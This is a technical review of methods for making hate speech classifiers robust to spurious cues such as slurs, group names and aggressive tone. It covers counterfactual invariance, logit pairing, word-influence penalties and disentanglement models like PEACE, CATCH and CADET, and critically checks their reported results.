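*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier f as counterfactually invariant to a cue if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the post as it would have been with the cue set to z.

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each post, so nobody can check this definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that an invariant classifier must meet on ordinary data. There are two, and which one applies depends on how the data came about:

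- **Within-label condition:** among hateful posts, the scores have the same distribution with and without the slur, and the same is true among harmless posts.
- **Overall condition:** across all posts, the scores have the same distribution with and without the slur.

The two conditions usually conflict. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 hateful posts, 300 of them with a slur, and 1,000 harmless posts, 30 of them with a slur. A classifier that gets every post right meets the within-label condition, because it flags all the hateful posts and none of the harmless ones, with or without the slur. But it breaks the overall condition, because it flags 91% of the posts with the slur and 42% of those without. The most accurate way to meet the overall condition is to flag 42% of both groups, which misses about 162 of the 300 hateful posts that contain the slur.

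### Whether the label or the text comes first

The within-label condition applies when the label causes the text, as when "hateful" describes the author's intent. Zhao and colleagues build this view into their model, which predicts hate only from its estimate of the author's motivation. On a forum where both hate and slurs are common, posts with slurs will also have more hateful content, so even a classifier that ignores slurs will give them higher scores on average. The difference should disappear only among posts with the same label.

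If "hateful" is an annotator's verdict, the text comes before the label, and the right condition depends on why the slur and the verdict are correlated. Suppose each forum's own moderators label its posts, and moderators happen to be stricter on the forum where slurs are common. The forum is then a confounder, and the overall condition applies. If the correlation instead comes from how researchers selected the posts, the within-label condition applies again, provided the slur itself has no effect on the verdict.

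Hate speech datasets fit neither of these last two cases well. They often combine platforms with different habits, and their creators often search for slurs or for posts that look abusive. The theorem covers confounding or selection when the text comes first, but not both together. The overall condition also assumes that the rest of the post is unrelated to the slur, which is false if a platform attracts people who are both more hateful and more likely to use slurs. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method then discards more information than necessary, as in the example with 162 missed posts. The within-label condition is therefore the safer default for hate speech.

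Veitch and colleagues turn a condition into a penalty using the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of scores are and is zero when their distributions are identical. The overall penalty compares scores for posts with and without the cue. The within-label penalty makes the same comparison separately for each label and adds the results.

They tested both penalties on BERT, using product reviews and natural language inference. In one test, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that they helped predict a review's rating, then switched the alteration in the test reviews. With the within-label penalty, only 1.4% of predictions changed. The best result for the overall penalty was 2.8%, and it lost much more accuracy in reaching low sensitivity. In another test, the classifier had to tell whether a review was about clothing, and sentiment was a misleading cue. The overall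 penalty is the wrong one for this task because the product comes before the text, and it made the classifier more sensitive to sentiment words than standard training did.

A classifier can meet the right condition without being invariant, because the conditions compare groups of posts, while invariance requires the prediction for each post to stay the same when its cue changes. This is partly an advantage for slurs. If a neutral group name replaces the slur in "You are a [slur]", the prediction often should change, and a perfect classifier still meets the within-label condition when it does. A penalty that compares the two versions directly would discourage this change.

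### Pairing the scores of swapped group names

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, introduced such a direct comparison for toxicity classifiers. Their cue is the identity term. During training, a program replaces each identity term in a comment x with another at random, which gives a copy x′. The method, called counterfactual logit pairing, adds the difference in log-odds (or "logits") to the loss:

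**total loss = prediction loss on x + λ × |log-odds of x − log-odds of x′|**

Garg and colleagues trained a neural network on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They used 35 identity terms for the swaps and held out others to test whether the effect carried over. For comparison, they also tried two other methods: replacing every training term with the same placeholder, and adding swapped copies to the training data. The gaps below are average changes in score when the group changes in a short, non-toxic comment from another forum.

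| Training | Gap, terms used in training | Gap, held-out terms | Toxicity of "Some people are gay" | Toxicity of "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Swapped copies added | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Logit pairing almost removed the gap for the terms it trained on and, unlike the placeholder, did not mark harmless sentences as toxic. Overall ranking quality (AUC) was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. But the gap for held-out terms fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. The classifier mostly learned to treat 35 particular words alike, and a developer would have to add any others to the list.

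The classifier also caught fewer toxic comments. Among toxic test comments with identity terms, the λ = 5 version missed 83 that the standard classifier caught and caught 20 that the standard classifier missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic because of the particular group named, as in "That's so gay", which becomes odd but harmless if "straight" replaces "gay". The penalty teaches the classifier to ignore the word that makes these comments toxic. The standard classifier may have been right about some of the other 56 only because it treated the group's name as a sign of toxicity.

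Garg and colleagues tried to protect such comments by applying the penalty only to non-toxic ones, but the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. A network stores each word as a list of numbers, and the penalty had made these lists nearly the same for all the trained terms, so the classifier could hardly tell the groups apart in any comment.

### Pairing only interchangeable groups

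Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, kept the pairing penalty but chose the swaps more carefully. Their cue is again a group's name. In a post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries, "Hispanics" can replace "Mexicans" and the post stays hateful, but "women" makes it nonsense. The method uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable each version of a sentence is. It pairs the original only with versions that are at least as probable:

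**allow x′ only if P(x′) ≥ P(x)**

The filter relies on stereotypes that GPT-2 has learned. If a post repeats a stereotype about one group, GPT-2 usually assigns the sentence a lower probability when another group is substituted, so the filter rejects the swap.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained BERT on posts from Stormfront and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The last two columns show how much the classifier's output varied between groups on neutral template sentences (lower is better).

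| Training | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Variation, Gab | Variation, Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.3 | 78.5 | 1.99 | 1.16 |
| Pair every swap in harmless posts | 70.0 | 77.6 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
| Pair with random words | 66.5 | 80.6 | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| Pair only swaps that pass the filter | 73.3 | 82.0 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

The filtered version did best in every column. On Stormfront, it raised F1 by 3.5 points, but replacing group names with random words also raised F1 by 2.1 points. So part of the improvement there may come from the penalty discouraging the classifier from relying heavily on any one word.

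The filter is only moderately reliable. When the researchers chose which of two swaps better preserved a post's hatefulness and plausibility, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. The penalty also seems to have affected more than the swaps that passed the filter. On stereotypical sentences, the Gab-trained classifier's variation fell from 2.22 to 0.75, a larger proportional drop than on neutral sentences. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues count this as an improvement in fairness. But if the filter is meant to let the classifier respond to stereotypes about particular groups, the drop is a warning sign. It resembles what happened when Garg and colleagues restricted their penalty.

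### A slur swap that keeps the label and one that changes it

Both studies swapped one group's name for another's. The same penalty could also be applied when a slur is swapped for the ordinary name of the same group, but its effect would depend on the post.

"Get these [slur]s out of our town" is hateful, and so is the same sentence with the group's ordinary name. If the classifier scores them 0.95 and 0.70, their log-odds are 2.94 and 0.85, and the penalty is 2.10 × λ. Raising the second score to 0.95 removes the penalty and also reduces the prediction loss, so λ can be high here without doing harm.

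Now take "You are a [slur]", with a slur for Muslims, and "You are a Muslim". The first is hateful and the second harmless. Suppose that both are in the training data with correct labels, that training can set their scores freely, and that the penalty counts the pair once. If the log-odds of the two posts are t and −t, the total loss is:

**2 ln(1 + e⁻ᵗ) + 2λt**

This is lowest when 1/(1 + eᵗ) = λ, so for λ below 0.5 the hateful post gets a score of 1 − λ and the harmless one a score of λ:

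| λ | "You are a [slur]" | "You are a Muslim" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At λ = 0.5, the classifier no longer distinguishes an attack from a statement of someone's religion. Garg and colleagues used weights of up to 5. A real network can't set each score separately, so it would lose this distinction more gradually as λ increases.

The result is worse if the training data contain only the slur version. Logit pairing doesn't need a label for the copy, so the copy may have no label to keep its score low. Training can then reduce both the classification loss and the pairing penalty by scoring "You are a Muslim" as confidently hateful. If the training data contain only "You are a Muslim", the slur version gets a low score instead.

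Filtering by probability would not catch slur swaps that remove the contempt. "You are a Muslim" is almost certainly more probable than the version with the slur, so it would pass. The filter can catch swaps in which the new group doesn't fit the stereotype, but a developer would need people, or a model that judges meaning, to decide which slur swaps preserve the label.

Hostile tone is harder still because there is no fixed list of words to replace. It can come from word order, punctuation or sarcasm, and rewriting a sentence to change its tone may also change its intent. Some researchers instead try to change the style in the model's internal representation of the text. Getting a classifier to treat "gay" and "straight" alike does not show that these methods work for tone.

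### Penalising the influence of particular words

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, don't need swaps. They estimate how much each group name contributes to a score and penalise that contribution directly:

**total loss = prediction loss + α × sum of φ(w)² over the group names w in the post**

Here α has the same role as λ, and φ(w) is the average drop in the hate score when the word w is masked. The average is taken over contexts that a language model creates by repeatedly replacing the words next to w. The penalty therefore limits what a group's name contributes across many contexts, but the classifier can still respond to a name in combination with "out of our town".

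They chose 25 group names for Gab and 10 for Stormfront from the words that a simple classifier associated most strongly with hate. To measure false positives, they used *New York Times* articles that contain these names and assumed that none of the articles is hateful. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, later repeated the experiments with the original code. The table gives the original result first, then the repeated one.

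| Training posts | Method | F1 | *Times* articles correctly not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | Standard | 67.9 / 60.1 | 77.8% / 70.5% |
| Gab | Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 / 64.2 | 83.2% / 74.6% |
| Stormfront | Standard | 55.4 / 56.5 | 92.3% / 91.9% |
| Stormfront | Penalty, α = 1 | 55.0 / 56.9 | 95.4% / 90.9% |

The penalty helped on Gab in both studies, although scores were lower throughout the repeat study. On Stormfront, the repeat study did not find the original reduction in false positives. Results for the articles varied by two to six percentage points between training runs, so either the original Stormfront reduction or its absence in the repeat study may be noise.

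Deleting the group names was a simpler way to avoid false positives. In the original Gab experiment, it raised the share of articles correctly labeled as not hateful to 89.8%, but the share of hateful posts caught fell from 66.8% to 60.1%. A stronger penalty (α = 1) did as well on the articles, at 90.1%, and caught 69.4% of the hateful posts. This is good evidence that a penalty can work better than deletion for group names.

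The penalty's effect on the other words matters more for style. Kennedy and colleagues listed the 20 words that contributed most to hate scores on Gab before and after the penalty. "Jews", "Islam", "Mexican" and "Muslim" were on the first list. "Mexican" dropped 51 places, and the other three dropped hundreds or more. An anti-Black slur topped both lists. "Traitor", "bastard", "poisoned" and "infection" entered the top 20 after the penalty.

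Kennedy and colleagues conclude that the classifier learned more from the context of group names. "Infection" supports this, because comparing people to a disease is a common form of dehumanisation. But "bastard" is a plain insult, and its rise of 814 places suggests the classifier came to rely more on style in at least one respect. The test for false positives would not reveal this problem because it used news articles, which contain few insults or reclaimed slurs.

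Kennedy and colleagues' penalty makes a classifier treat group names more evenly, but it did not help BERT detect hate in posts from other sources. In *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on one of three datasets and tested it on another, for all six combinations. The average macro-F1 was 57.3 with standard training, 54.3 with the penalty applied to the full list of group names, and 56.0 with the penalty applied to lists chosen separately for each training set.

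### Grammar patterns as cues

Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, come closer to measuring the effect of tone. They used a program that learns recurring sentence structures to find those associated with hate in nine datasets. Of 180 such patterns, 8.8% were absolute expressions such as "all the", 7.2% were hashtags followed by an insult, 6.7% were phrases about aggressive actions, and 2.8% were in capital letters. Many of the rest had no common theme.

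To decide which patterns are spurious, they calculate:

**relative spuriousness = effect on a classifier trained on one dataset − average effect on classifiers trained on each dataset**

A pattern's effect is how much the predicted probability of the correct label falls when the pattern is missing. If a pattern such as "The wall is" raises the probability of hate by 0.30 in one classifier and by 0.05 on average, its relative spuriousness is 0.25. Most of the patterns scored below 0.2, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that they barely affect predictions, even though they correlate with the label.

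That is reassuring about odd phrases from single datasets but less so about slurs and aggressive language, because the measure finds only cues whose effect differs between datasets. If a slur raises the probability by 0.40 in one classifier and by 0.38 on average, its relative spuriousness is only 0.02, even if all the classifiers get many reclaimed uses wrong. Zhang and colleagues also studied only explicit hate, so they didn't test whether classifiers miss implicit hate because it lacks aggressive language.

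Their remedy is new training data instead of a penalty. They used GPT-3 to write harmless sentences containing group names and to rephrase posts to remove spurious patterns, then dropped sentences that a vote among several classifiers judged hateful. Average macro-F1 across the nine datasets was 75.3 with standard training, 84.0 when BERT first trained on all nine datasets together, and 86.4 when the generated sentences were added, so most of the gain came from using more datasets.

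The generated sentences raised F1 more on a separate test set, from 82.5 to 88.5. But GPT-3 also wrote the harmless half of that test set, so a classifier that had learned to treat GPT-3's style as harmless would do well on it.

### Using the classifier's own mistakes to find the cue

All these methods first identify a word or pattern. *Learn from Failure* (Jiang, 2025) uses the classifier's errors instead, so nobody has to specify whether the cue is a slur, a group's name or a wider pattern of wording. If a classifier catches one hateful post and misses another, the second may lack the surface cue the classifier relies on. The method trains the classifier to represent the two posts similarly, so that the cue separates them less. It does the same with harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags and those it correctly leaves alone.

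The method belongs to contrastive learning, in which training brings the representations of some examples closer together and moves others apart. For post i, the added term is:

**−(1/|P|) × sum over p in P of ln[exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / sum over a of exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ)]**

Here zᵢ is the list of numbers that represents post i, and the product zᵢ·zₚ is large when two posts have similar representations. P contains posts with the same true label as i but the opposite prediction, and a runs over every other post in the same training batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly the closest posts count. The term is small when i is closer to the posts in P than to the rest. To keep P small, the method selects the posts least similar to i, since their similarity to i can increase the most.

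Jiang trained BERT on either the Implicit Hate Corpus or the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset of posts with notes on the stereotypes they imply. The table shows macro-F1 on the training dataset and average macro-F1 on two other datasets.

| Training dataset | Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Standard | 78.6 | 59.9 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Jiang's method | 77.4 | 61.9 |
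| Implicit Hate Corpus | With extra versions of posts | 78.4 | 64.0 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Standard | 84.1 | 60.3 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Jiang's method | 83.3 | 60.7 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | With extra versions of posts | 84.3 | 61.7 |

Scores on other datasets rose in every case, but the method alone added only 0.4 to 2.0 points. The extra versions contributed at least as much. They included written statements of what a post implies, which give the classifier information about meaning that it would otherwise have to infer. The method alone did no better than the best earlier contrastive method in the comparison, which averaged 62.0 and 60.8 on the other datasets.

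The approach assumes that mistakes reveal spurious cues, but a classifier can also disagree with a label because the hate is obscure or the label is wrong. Many labels in the Implicit Hate Corpus are uncertain. If a harmless tweet is labeled "hateful", Jiang's method treats the classifier's correct prediction as an error and makes the tweet look more like real hate. Jiang doesn't report false positive rates or test the classifier on harmless posts that contain slurs, so it is unclear which cues the classifier stopped using.

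### Finding the cue and enough examples of it

Word-based penalties can only correct for cues on the developer's list. Bose and colleagues partly solve this by updating the list during training. After each pass through the training data, their program uses the classifier's errors on a small labelled sample from the new source to find words that contributed strongly to wrong predictions of a label but not to correct predictions of the same label. It keeps the words that are also influential in the original data, and the next pass penalises the classifier for relying on them.

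The method raised average macro-F1 from 57.3 to between 58.4 and 58.9, depending on how the program measured a word's contribution. Adding known group names to the list gave 58.8 to 59.0. The advantage over a fixed list is small, since penalising only a longer list of group names reached 58.8 in the best case. The method also requires about 1,000 labelled posts from the platform where the classifier will work, so it cannot be used on a platform that nobody has sampled yet.

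Other researchers look for words that affect the label itself. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* separates these words from spurious ones with a second classifier that uses pairs of similar texts, and reports moderate to high accuracy. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that a word's measured effect shrinks when the sentence contains other words that matter, so testing one word at a time could mislabel genuine cues as spurious. They estimate the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency instead, but they tested this on sentiment, where a word's role is more stable than a slur's.

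Even when the cue is known, the within-label penalty can compare scores only if the data include both hateful and harmless posts with and without the slur. Veitch and colleagues call a version of this requirement overlap, and they rely on it to prove that an invariant classifier is the best choice when the correlation might change. If every training post with the slur is hateful, a classifier can't learn from the data how a reclaimed use differs from an attack.

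A few examples may not be enough either, because programs usually calculate the penalty on small batches. If 30 of 2,000 posts are harmless and contain the slur, about 62% of random batches of 32 posts will include none of them. The developer can include some in every batch, but the classifier will then see the same 30 posts repeatedly. Edited pairs of posts could supply the missing examples if the editors keep the slur and change the intent.

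Jiang's method has a related weakness because it can pair posts only while the classifier still makes mistakes on its training data. Once a large model fits nearly all its training posts, the method has few errors to learn from, even on the kinds of post the model will get wrong in other data.

### Who bears the loss of accuracy

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that, for simple linear models with too little training data, removing a spurious cue can reduce accuracy even when the rest of the input contains all the information needed. In the paper's example, the correct output is 2a + 2b, where a and b are genuine features, and the spurious cue equals a + kb for some number k. The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so the cue is 1 and the correct output is 2.

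Without the cue, the model learns 2a and ignores b, which doesn't vary in the training data. With the cue, it splits the weight evenly and learns a + cue, which equals 2a + kb. If k = 2, this is exactly right, and removing the cue makes the model worse. If k = −2, the cue gives b the wrong sign, and removing it helps. Which groups gain therefore depends on features missing from the training data. Khani and Liang also prove that making the cue equally common under each label doesn't determine whether removing it helps or hurts.

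They found the same unevenness with real toxicity data. They selected about 11,000 Wikipedia comments containing any of 17 identity terms and trained on 500 of them. Replacing the terms with a placeholder lowered overall accuracy only from 90.1% to 89.0%. But accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 percentage points, while accuracy on non-toxic comments with the word rose by 19.

This does not justify keeping the cue. The classifier that used identity terms had an accuracy of only 74.9% when it had to classify each comment correctly even after the worst possible change of term. Removing the terms also narrowed the largest accuracy gap between groups, from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points on non-toxic ones. Performance worsened for groups whose names had previously helped the classifier catch abuse against them.

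Khani and Liang propose self-training as a remedy. The classifier that uses the cue first labels a large set of unlabelled comments, and a second classifier learns from these labels without seeing the cue. This recovers all the lost accuracy in their linear model and about half of it on the toxicity data, where accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.6%. They attribute some of the remaining loss to comments whose toxicity depends on the group named and to biased labels, such as a "toxic" label on a comment that only said a user was gay. More labelled data should also help, since their example depends on features that the training data didn't cover.

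Their theory also predicts that removing one spurious cue can increase reliance on another. In a version with two cues that overlap in the training data, each gets a weight of 2/3, and deleting one raises the weight of the other to 1. This could explain why "bastard" became more important when Kennedy and colleagues penalised group names. A developer who penalises one cue should therefore retest the others, using harmless posts that contain slurs and insults as well as hateful posts that contain neither.

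## Separating intent from style inside the model

No list of words captures hostile tone, so it can't be removed by swapping or masking words. Some researchers instead try to isolate it in the model's representation of a post, the numbers a network computes before classifying the post. Disentanglement splits this representation into parts that each carry one factor, such as intent, target or style. A classifier that receives only the intent part should not be affected by style.

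Paras Sheth, Huan Liu and their colleagues developed this idea for hate speech in four methods: PEACE (2023), CATCH and HateWATCH (both 2024), and CADET (2026). They differ in whether they treat an aggressive tone as a dependable sign of hate or as a distraction from it.

### Sentiment and aggression as guides

In *PEACE*, Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) looked for cues that indicate hate on every platform. They chose a post's overall sentiment and its aggression, and called both causal. They reasoned that people write hateful posts to denigrate someone, and that anonymity makes them more aggressive online.

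PEACE combines three copies of RoBERTa. One has already learned to classify sentiment and another to detect aggression, and both stay fixed while the third learns to detect hate speech. Each fixed copy gives every word an attention weight, which measures how much that copy draws on the word. A small network merges the two sets of weights into one, and the merged weights rescale the third copy's representation of each word.

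According to the published equations, the classifier then uses only the representation of a marker that summarises the whole post. The cues can therefore affect the classification only through a single number that rescales this summary. Attention weights also show which words influenced the sentiment network, but not whether it classified the post as positive or negative.

PEACE still transferred better between platforms than the models it was compared with. Sheth and colleagues trained it on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.70 over the 20 combinations, compared with 0.65 for HateXplain and 0.64 for HateBERT, two versions of BERT adapted to hate speech. Leaving out the cues lowered F1 by 5% to 13%, and the aggression cue usually helped more than the sentiment cue. Part of this gain may come from extra data, because the aggression network was trained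 on many labelled posts that a plain RoBERTa classifier was not trained on. Sheth and colleagues describe detecting aggression and hate as very similar tasks.

On Facebook comments about migrants and LGBTQ+ people, PEACE made more errors on offensive comments, which tend to be implicit, than on calls for violence. One offensive comment asks why so many migrants are young men who aren't fighting for their own country. The cues are less useful for calm insinuations like this, which contain little aggression to detect.

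### Taking the target out

*Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) presents CATCH, a model that learns on its own which features indicate hate. The paper observes that users of different platforms attack different groups, citing research that found more sexist hate on YouTube and more racist hate on Twitter. CATCH therefore separates a post's target from everything else in the post and predicts hate from the rest.

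It does this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a code and learns to rebuild the data from it:

1. RoBERTa turns the post into a representation.
2. One small network converts the representation into continuous numbers, the "causal" part. Another converts it into a choice among kinds of target, such as race, religion or disability.
3. BART, a language model that generates text, rebuilds the post from the two parts together.
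4. A classifier predicts the hate label from the causal part alone.

The second part learns to represent the target from labels. Nothing in the training loss stops the causal part from representing the target as well, so the separation may be incomplete.

When trained on one platform and tested on another, CATCH had an average macro-F1 of 0.66 across the 12 platform pairs, compared with 0.62 for PEACE and 0.61 for HateBERT. When trained and tested on the same platform, CATCH averaged 0.81 and HateBERT 0.89. Both differences are expected if CATCH discards cues that work on only one platform.

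Few datasets label the target, so Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement*, designed HateWATCH to work without such labels. The model guesses each post's target and then learns from its more confident guesses. It measures confidence as:

**confidence = 1 − H/ln C**

Here C is the number of possible targets and H is the entropy of the guess, which is zero when the model gives one target all the probability and ln C when it gives every target the same probability. HateWATCH keeps guesses with a confidence of at least 0.95. It then pulls together the target parts of posts with the same guess and pushes apart those with different guesses.

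HateWATCH's inferred target labels worked almost as well as true labels. When Sheth and colleagues trained on Gab and tested on YouTube, macro-F1 was 0.59 without target labels, 0.60 with labels from GPT-4, 0.65 with HateWATCH and 0.66 with true labels. GPT-4 got 15% to 20% of the targets wrong, which may explain why its labels helped so little. HateWATCH's larger benefit is harder to explain, since groups that a model forms by itself could reflect topic or dialect as easily as target.

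### Is aggression part of hate or part of style?

In PEACE, Sheth and colleagues give aggression as an example of a causal feature that stays constant across platforms, observing that foul language aimed at one group can often be aimed at another with little change. CATCH is more doubtful, noting that sentiment and aggression suit explicit hate better than implicit hate. In CADET, Zhao and colleagues take nearly the opposite view to PEACE. They treat aggressive syntax and overt hostility, like slurs, as surface patterns that a classifier should ignore.

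In the causal graph at the start, aggression is an effect of hateful intent and not a cause of the label. Aggression can still be good evidence of hate, but how good depends on the platform. Suppose that on a lax forum 60% of hateful posts and 20% of harmless ones are aggressive, while on a strict forum the shares are 10% and 5% (invented figures). An aggressive tone then triples the odds that a post is hateful on the first forum and doubles them on the second, where 90% of hateful posts are not aggressive. PEACE assumes that the relationship between aggression and hate does not change in this way between platforms.

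HateWATCH counts tweets labelled "offensive" in the Davidson dataset as hateful, and PEACE's cues are genuine signs of hate under a label that broad. CADET's view better fits a definition based on intent and target, except for posts like "You are a [slur]".

### How CADET divides a post

CADET's causal graph replaces the platform in the earlier graph with a broader context that includes the political situation, and it makes the label depend on this context and the author's motivation instead of intent and target. In a workshop version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues add a "true" motivation that the context does not affect, and CADET's goal becomes learning that motivation.

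Neither version has an arrow from target to label. This is a problem if hate speech requires a protected target, because contempt for a religion would then count as hate speech, while the same contempt for a football team would not. CADET's classifier can tell these posts apart only if the intent part contains some information about the target, which other terms in the loss discourage.

CADET starts with RoBERTa's representation of the post and derives four parts from it. Intent is a list of 768 continuous numbers and context a list of 256. Target is a choice among groups, and style is a choice between explicit and implicit. Small networks then blend the context into each of the other three parts. Training minimises a weighted sum of nine losses:

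| Loss | What it rewards | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting the hate label from the intent part | 2.0 |
| Target | Predicting the target group from the target part | 0.5 |
| Style | Predicting explicit or implicit from the style part | 1.0 |
| Adversarial | Hiding the context from the other three parts | 1.0 |
| Orthogonality | Keeping the four parts dissimilar | 3.0 |
| Reconstruction | Rebuilding the post from all four parts | 0.5 |
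| Counterfactual consistency | Giving the same verdict after a style flip | 0.5 |
| Cycle consistency | Recovering the post after flipping the style and flipping it back | 0.5 |
| KL | Keeping the parts close to standard distributions | 0.1 |

Zhao and colleagues found it hard to optimise all the losses at once, so they introduced some of them gradually over the first epochs (passes through the training data).

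The adversarial loss uses extra networks trained to predict the context part from each of the other parts. Their gradient is reversed before it reaches the rest of the model, which therefore learns to make these predictions fail. This is meant to keep information about the platform out of the intent part. But the context has no labels, so the loss hides whatever the context part happens to contain. Two of the four datasets in the experiments come entirely from Twitter, and one consists of posts written for research. A model trained on any one of these three has little chance to learn how platforms differ.

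The orthogonality loss converts each part into a list of 128 numbers and penalises the squared cosine similarity between every pair of lists. The similarity is zero when two lists are perpendicular, but perpendicular lists can still contain the same information. If the model also learns the conversions, it could use only the first 32 numbers for intent and only the next 32 for style. The loss for that pair would be zero even if both parts held the same facts about the post.

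### A style flip that leaves the verdict untouched

The style flip is CADET's version of a counterfactual, made without anyone having to write a new post. As printed, the equations are:

**style after the flip = 1 − style before the flip**

**intent, target and context after the flip = intent, target and context before the flip**

**consistency loss = (score from intent before − score from intent after)²**

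The classifier uses only the intent part, which the flip leaves unchanged. The two scores are therefore identical and the loss is zero for every post, however much the classifier relies on style. If a slur has influenced the intent part, the flip does not remove that influence. Random noise in the network could make the scores differ slightly, but the loss would then train the classifier to withstand noise.

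Yet when Zhao and colleagues removed this loss, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.75, more than when they removed any other single loss. Their program may do something the equations leave out, such as turning the flipped parts back into text and extracting a new intent part from that text. Comparing the old and new intent parts would be a real test of style. The drop could also reflect chance differences between training runs.

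### Results across styles

Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on explicit posts and tested them on implicit ones, then did the reverse. They used ISHate, the Implicit Hate Corpus, AbuseEval (tweets labelled for offensive and abusive language) and DynaHate (Vidgen and colleagues' dataset). The table adds the share of hateful posts in each file, taken from the data card of *Implicit-Explicit Hate Speech Corpus (IE-HSC)* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2026), and the F1 for hate that a program would get by flagging every post.

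| Test | Hateful posts in training | Hateful posts in test | Flag everything | RoBERTa | HateWATCH | CADET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit to implicit** | | | | | | |
| ISHate | 86.0% | 67.4% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| AbuseEval | 98.8% | 14.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| DynaHate | 64.1% | 49.6% | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
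| **Implicit to explicit** | | | | | | |
| ISHate | 67.2% | 86.3% | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 36.2% | 70.8% | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AbuseEval | 14.7% | 98.1% | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DynaHate | 50.2% | 65.6% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

CADET's average F1 is 0.815 for transfer from explicit to implicit hate speech, compared with 0.70 for HateWATCH. In the other direction, Zhao and colleagues report an average of 0.885, which is correct only if the AbuseEval score is 0.90. Their table lists that score as 0.99, which would make the average 0.91.

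CADET's scores from implicit to explicit are not impressive given the share of hate in the datasets. Flagging every post as hateful does as well or slightly better on three of the four datasets, and CADET clearly beats it only on DynaHate. From explicit to implicit, CADET beats this baseline on every dataset, so it must distinguish hateful posts from harmless ones to some extent.

### Why the standard classifiers did so badly

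Zhao and colleagues say that standard classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa failed because they rely on surface cues. But a classifier that relies on slurs should miss implicit hate, and these classifiers missed very little of it. On AbuseEval's implicit posts, BERT had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.14, the same scores it would get by flagging every post. Its precision and recall on the other two datasets imply that it flagged more than 90% of the harmless posts in ISHate and about 80% of those in the Implicit Hate Corpus.

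The share of hateful posts in the training data explains this better. AbuseEval's explicit training file has 2,353 posts, and only about 28 are harmless. A classifier trained on them can keep its average error low by labeling every post hateful. In the reverse direction, only 14.7% of the training posts are hateful, and BERT missed 56% of the hate. On DynaHate, where the share of hateful posts differs least between training and test, RoBERTa scored 0.78 and 0.90, not far behind CADET.

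Zhao and colleagues sampled CADET's training posts to balance the two labels and gave more weight to errors on the rarer label. They describe no such correction for the other classifiers, for which they used the recommended settings. CADET's advantage could therefore come largely from balancing and little from disentanglement.

CADET also found less implicit hate than BERT on all four datasets. On DynaHate, for instance, its recall was 0.81 and BERT's was 0.87. CADET's higher F1 comes from flagging far fewer harmless posts. That is useful, but the test's name suggests a different improvement, in recognising hate without slurs.

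### Scores that do not measure the same thing

Zhao and colleagues call their measure macro-F1, but several scores in the table can't be macro-F1. A program that flags all of AbuseEval's implicit posts would have an F1 of 0.25 for hate and 0 for harmless posts, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, would be 0.12. BERT's reported score is 0.25, the same as that program's F1 for hate alone.

Other rows can't be F1 for hate alone. On AbuseEval's explicit posts, HateWATCH has a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.69. If those figures were for hate alone, HateWATCH would have caught about 399 of the test's roughly 578 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 163 harmless ones, but the test contains only about 11 harmless tweets. The same arithmetic shows that the scores for PEACE, HateBERT and HateXplain on this test can't be for hate alone either.

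Those four rows may be averages over both labels or come from different test files, and either would make it unsafe to compare them with CADET. CADET's precision of 0.98 and recall of 1.00 on these tweets match those of a program that flags every tweet. Such a program would have a macro-F1 of 0.50, below the 0.70 reported for HateWATCH.

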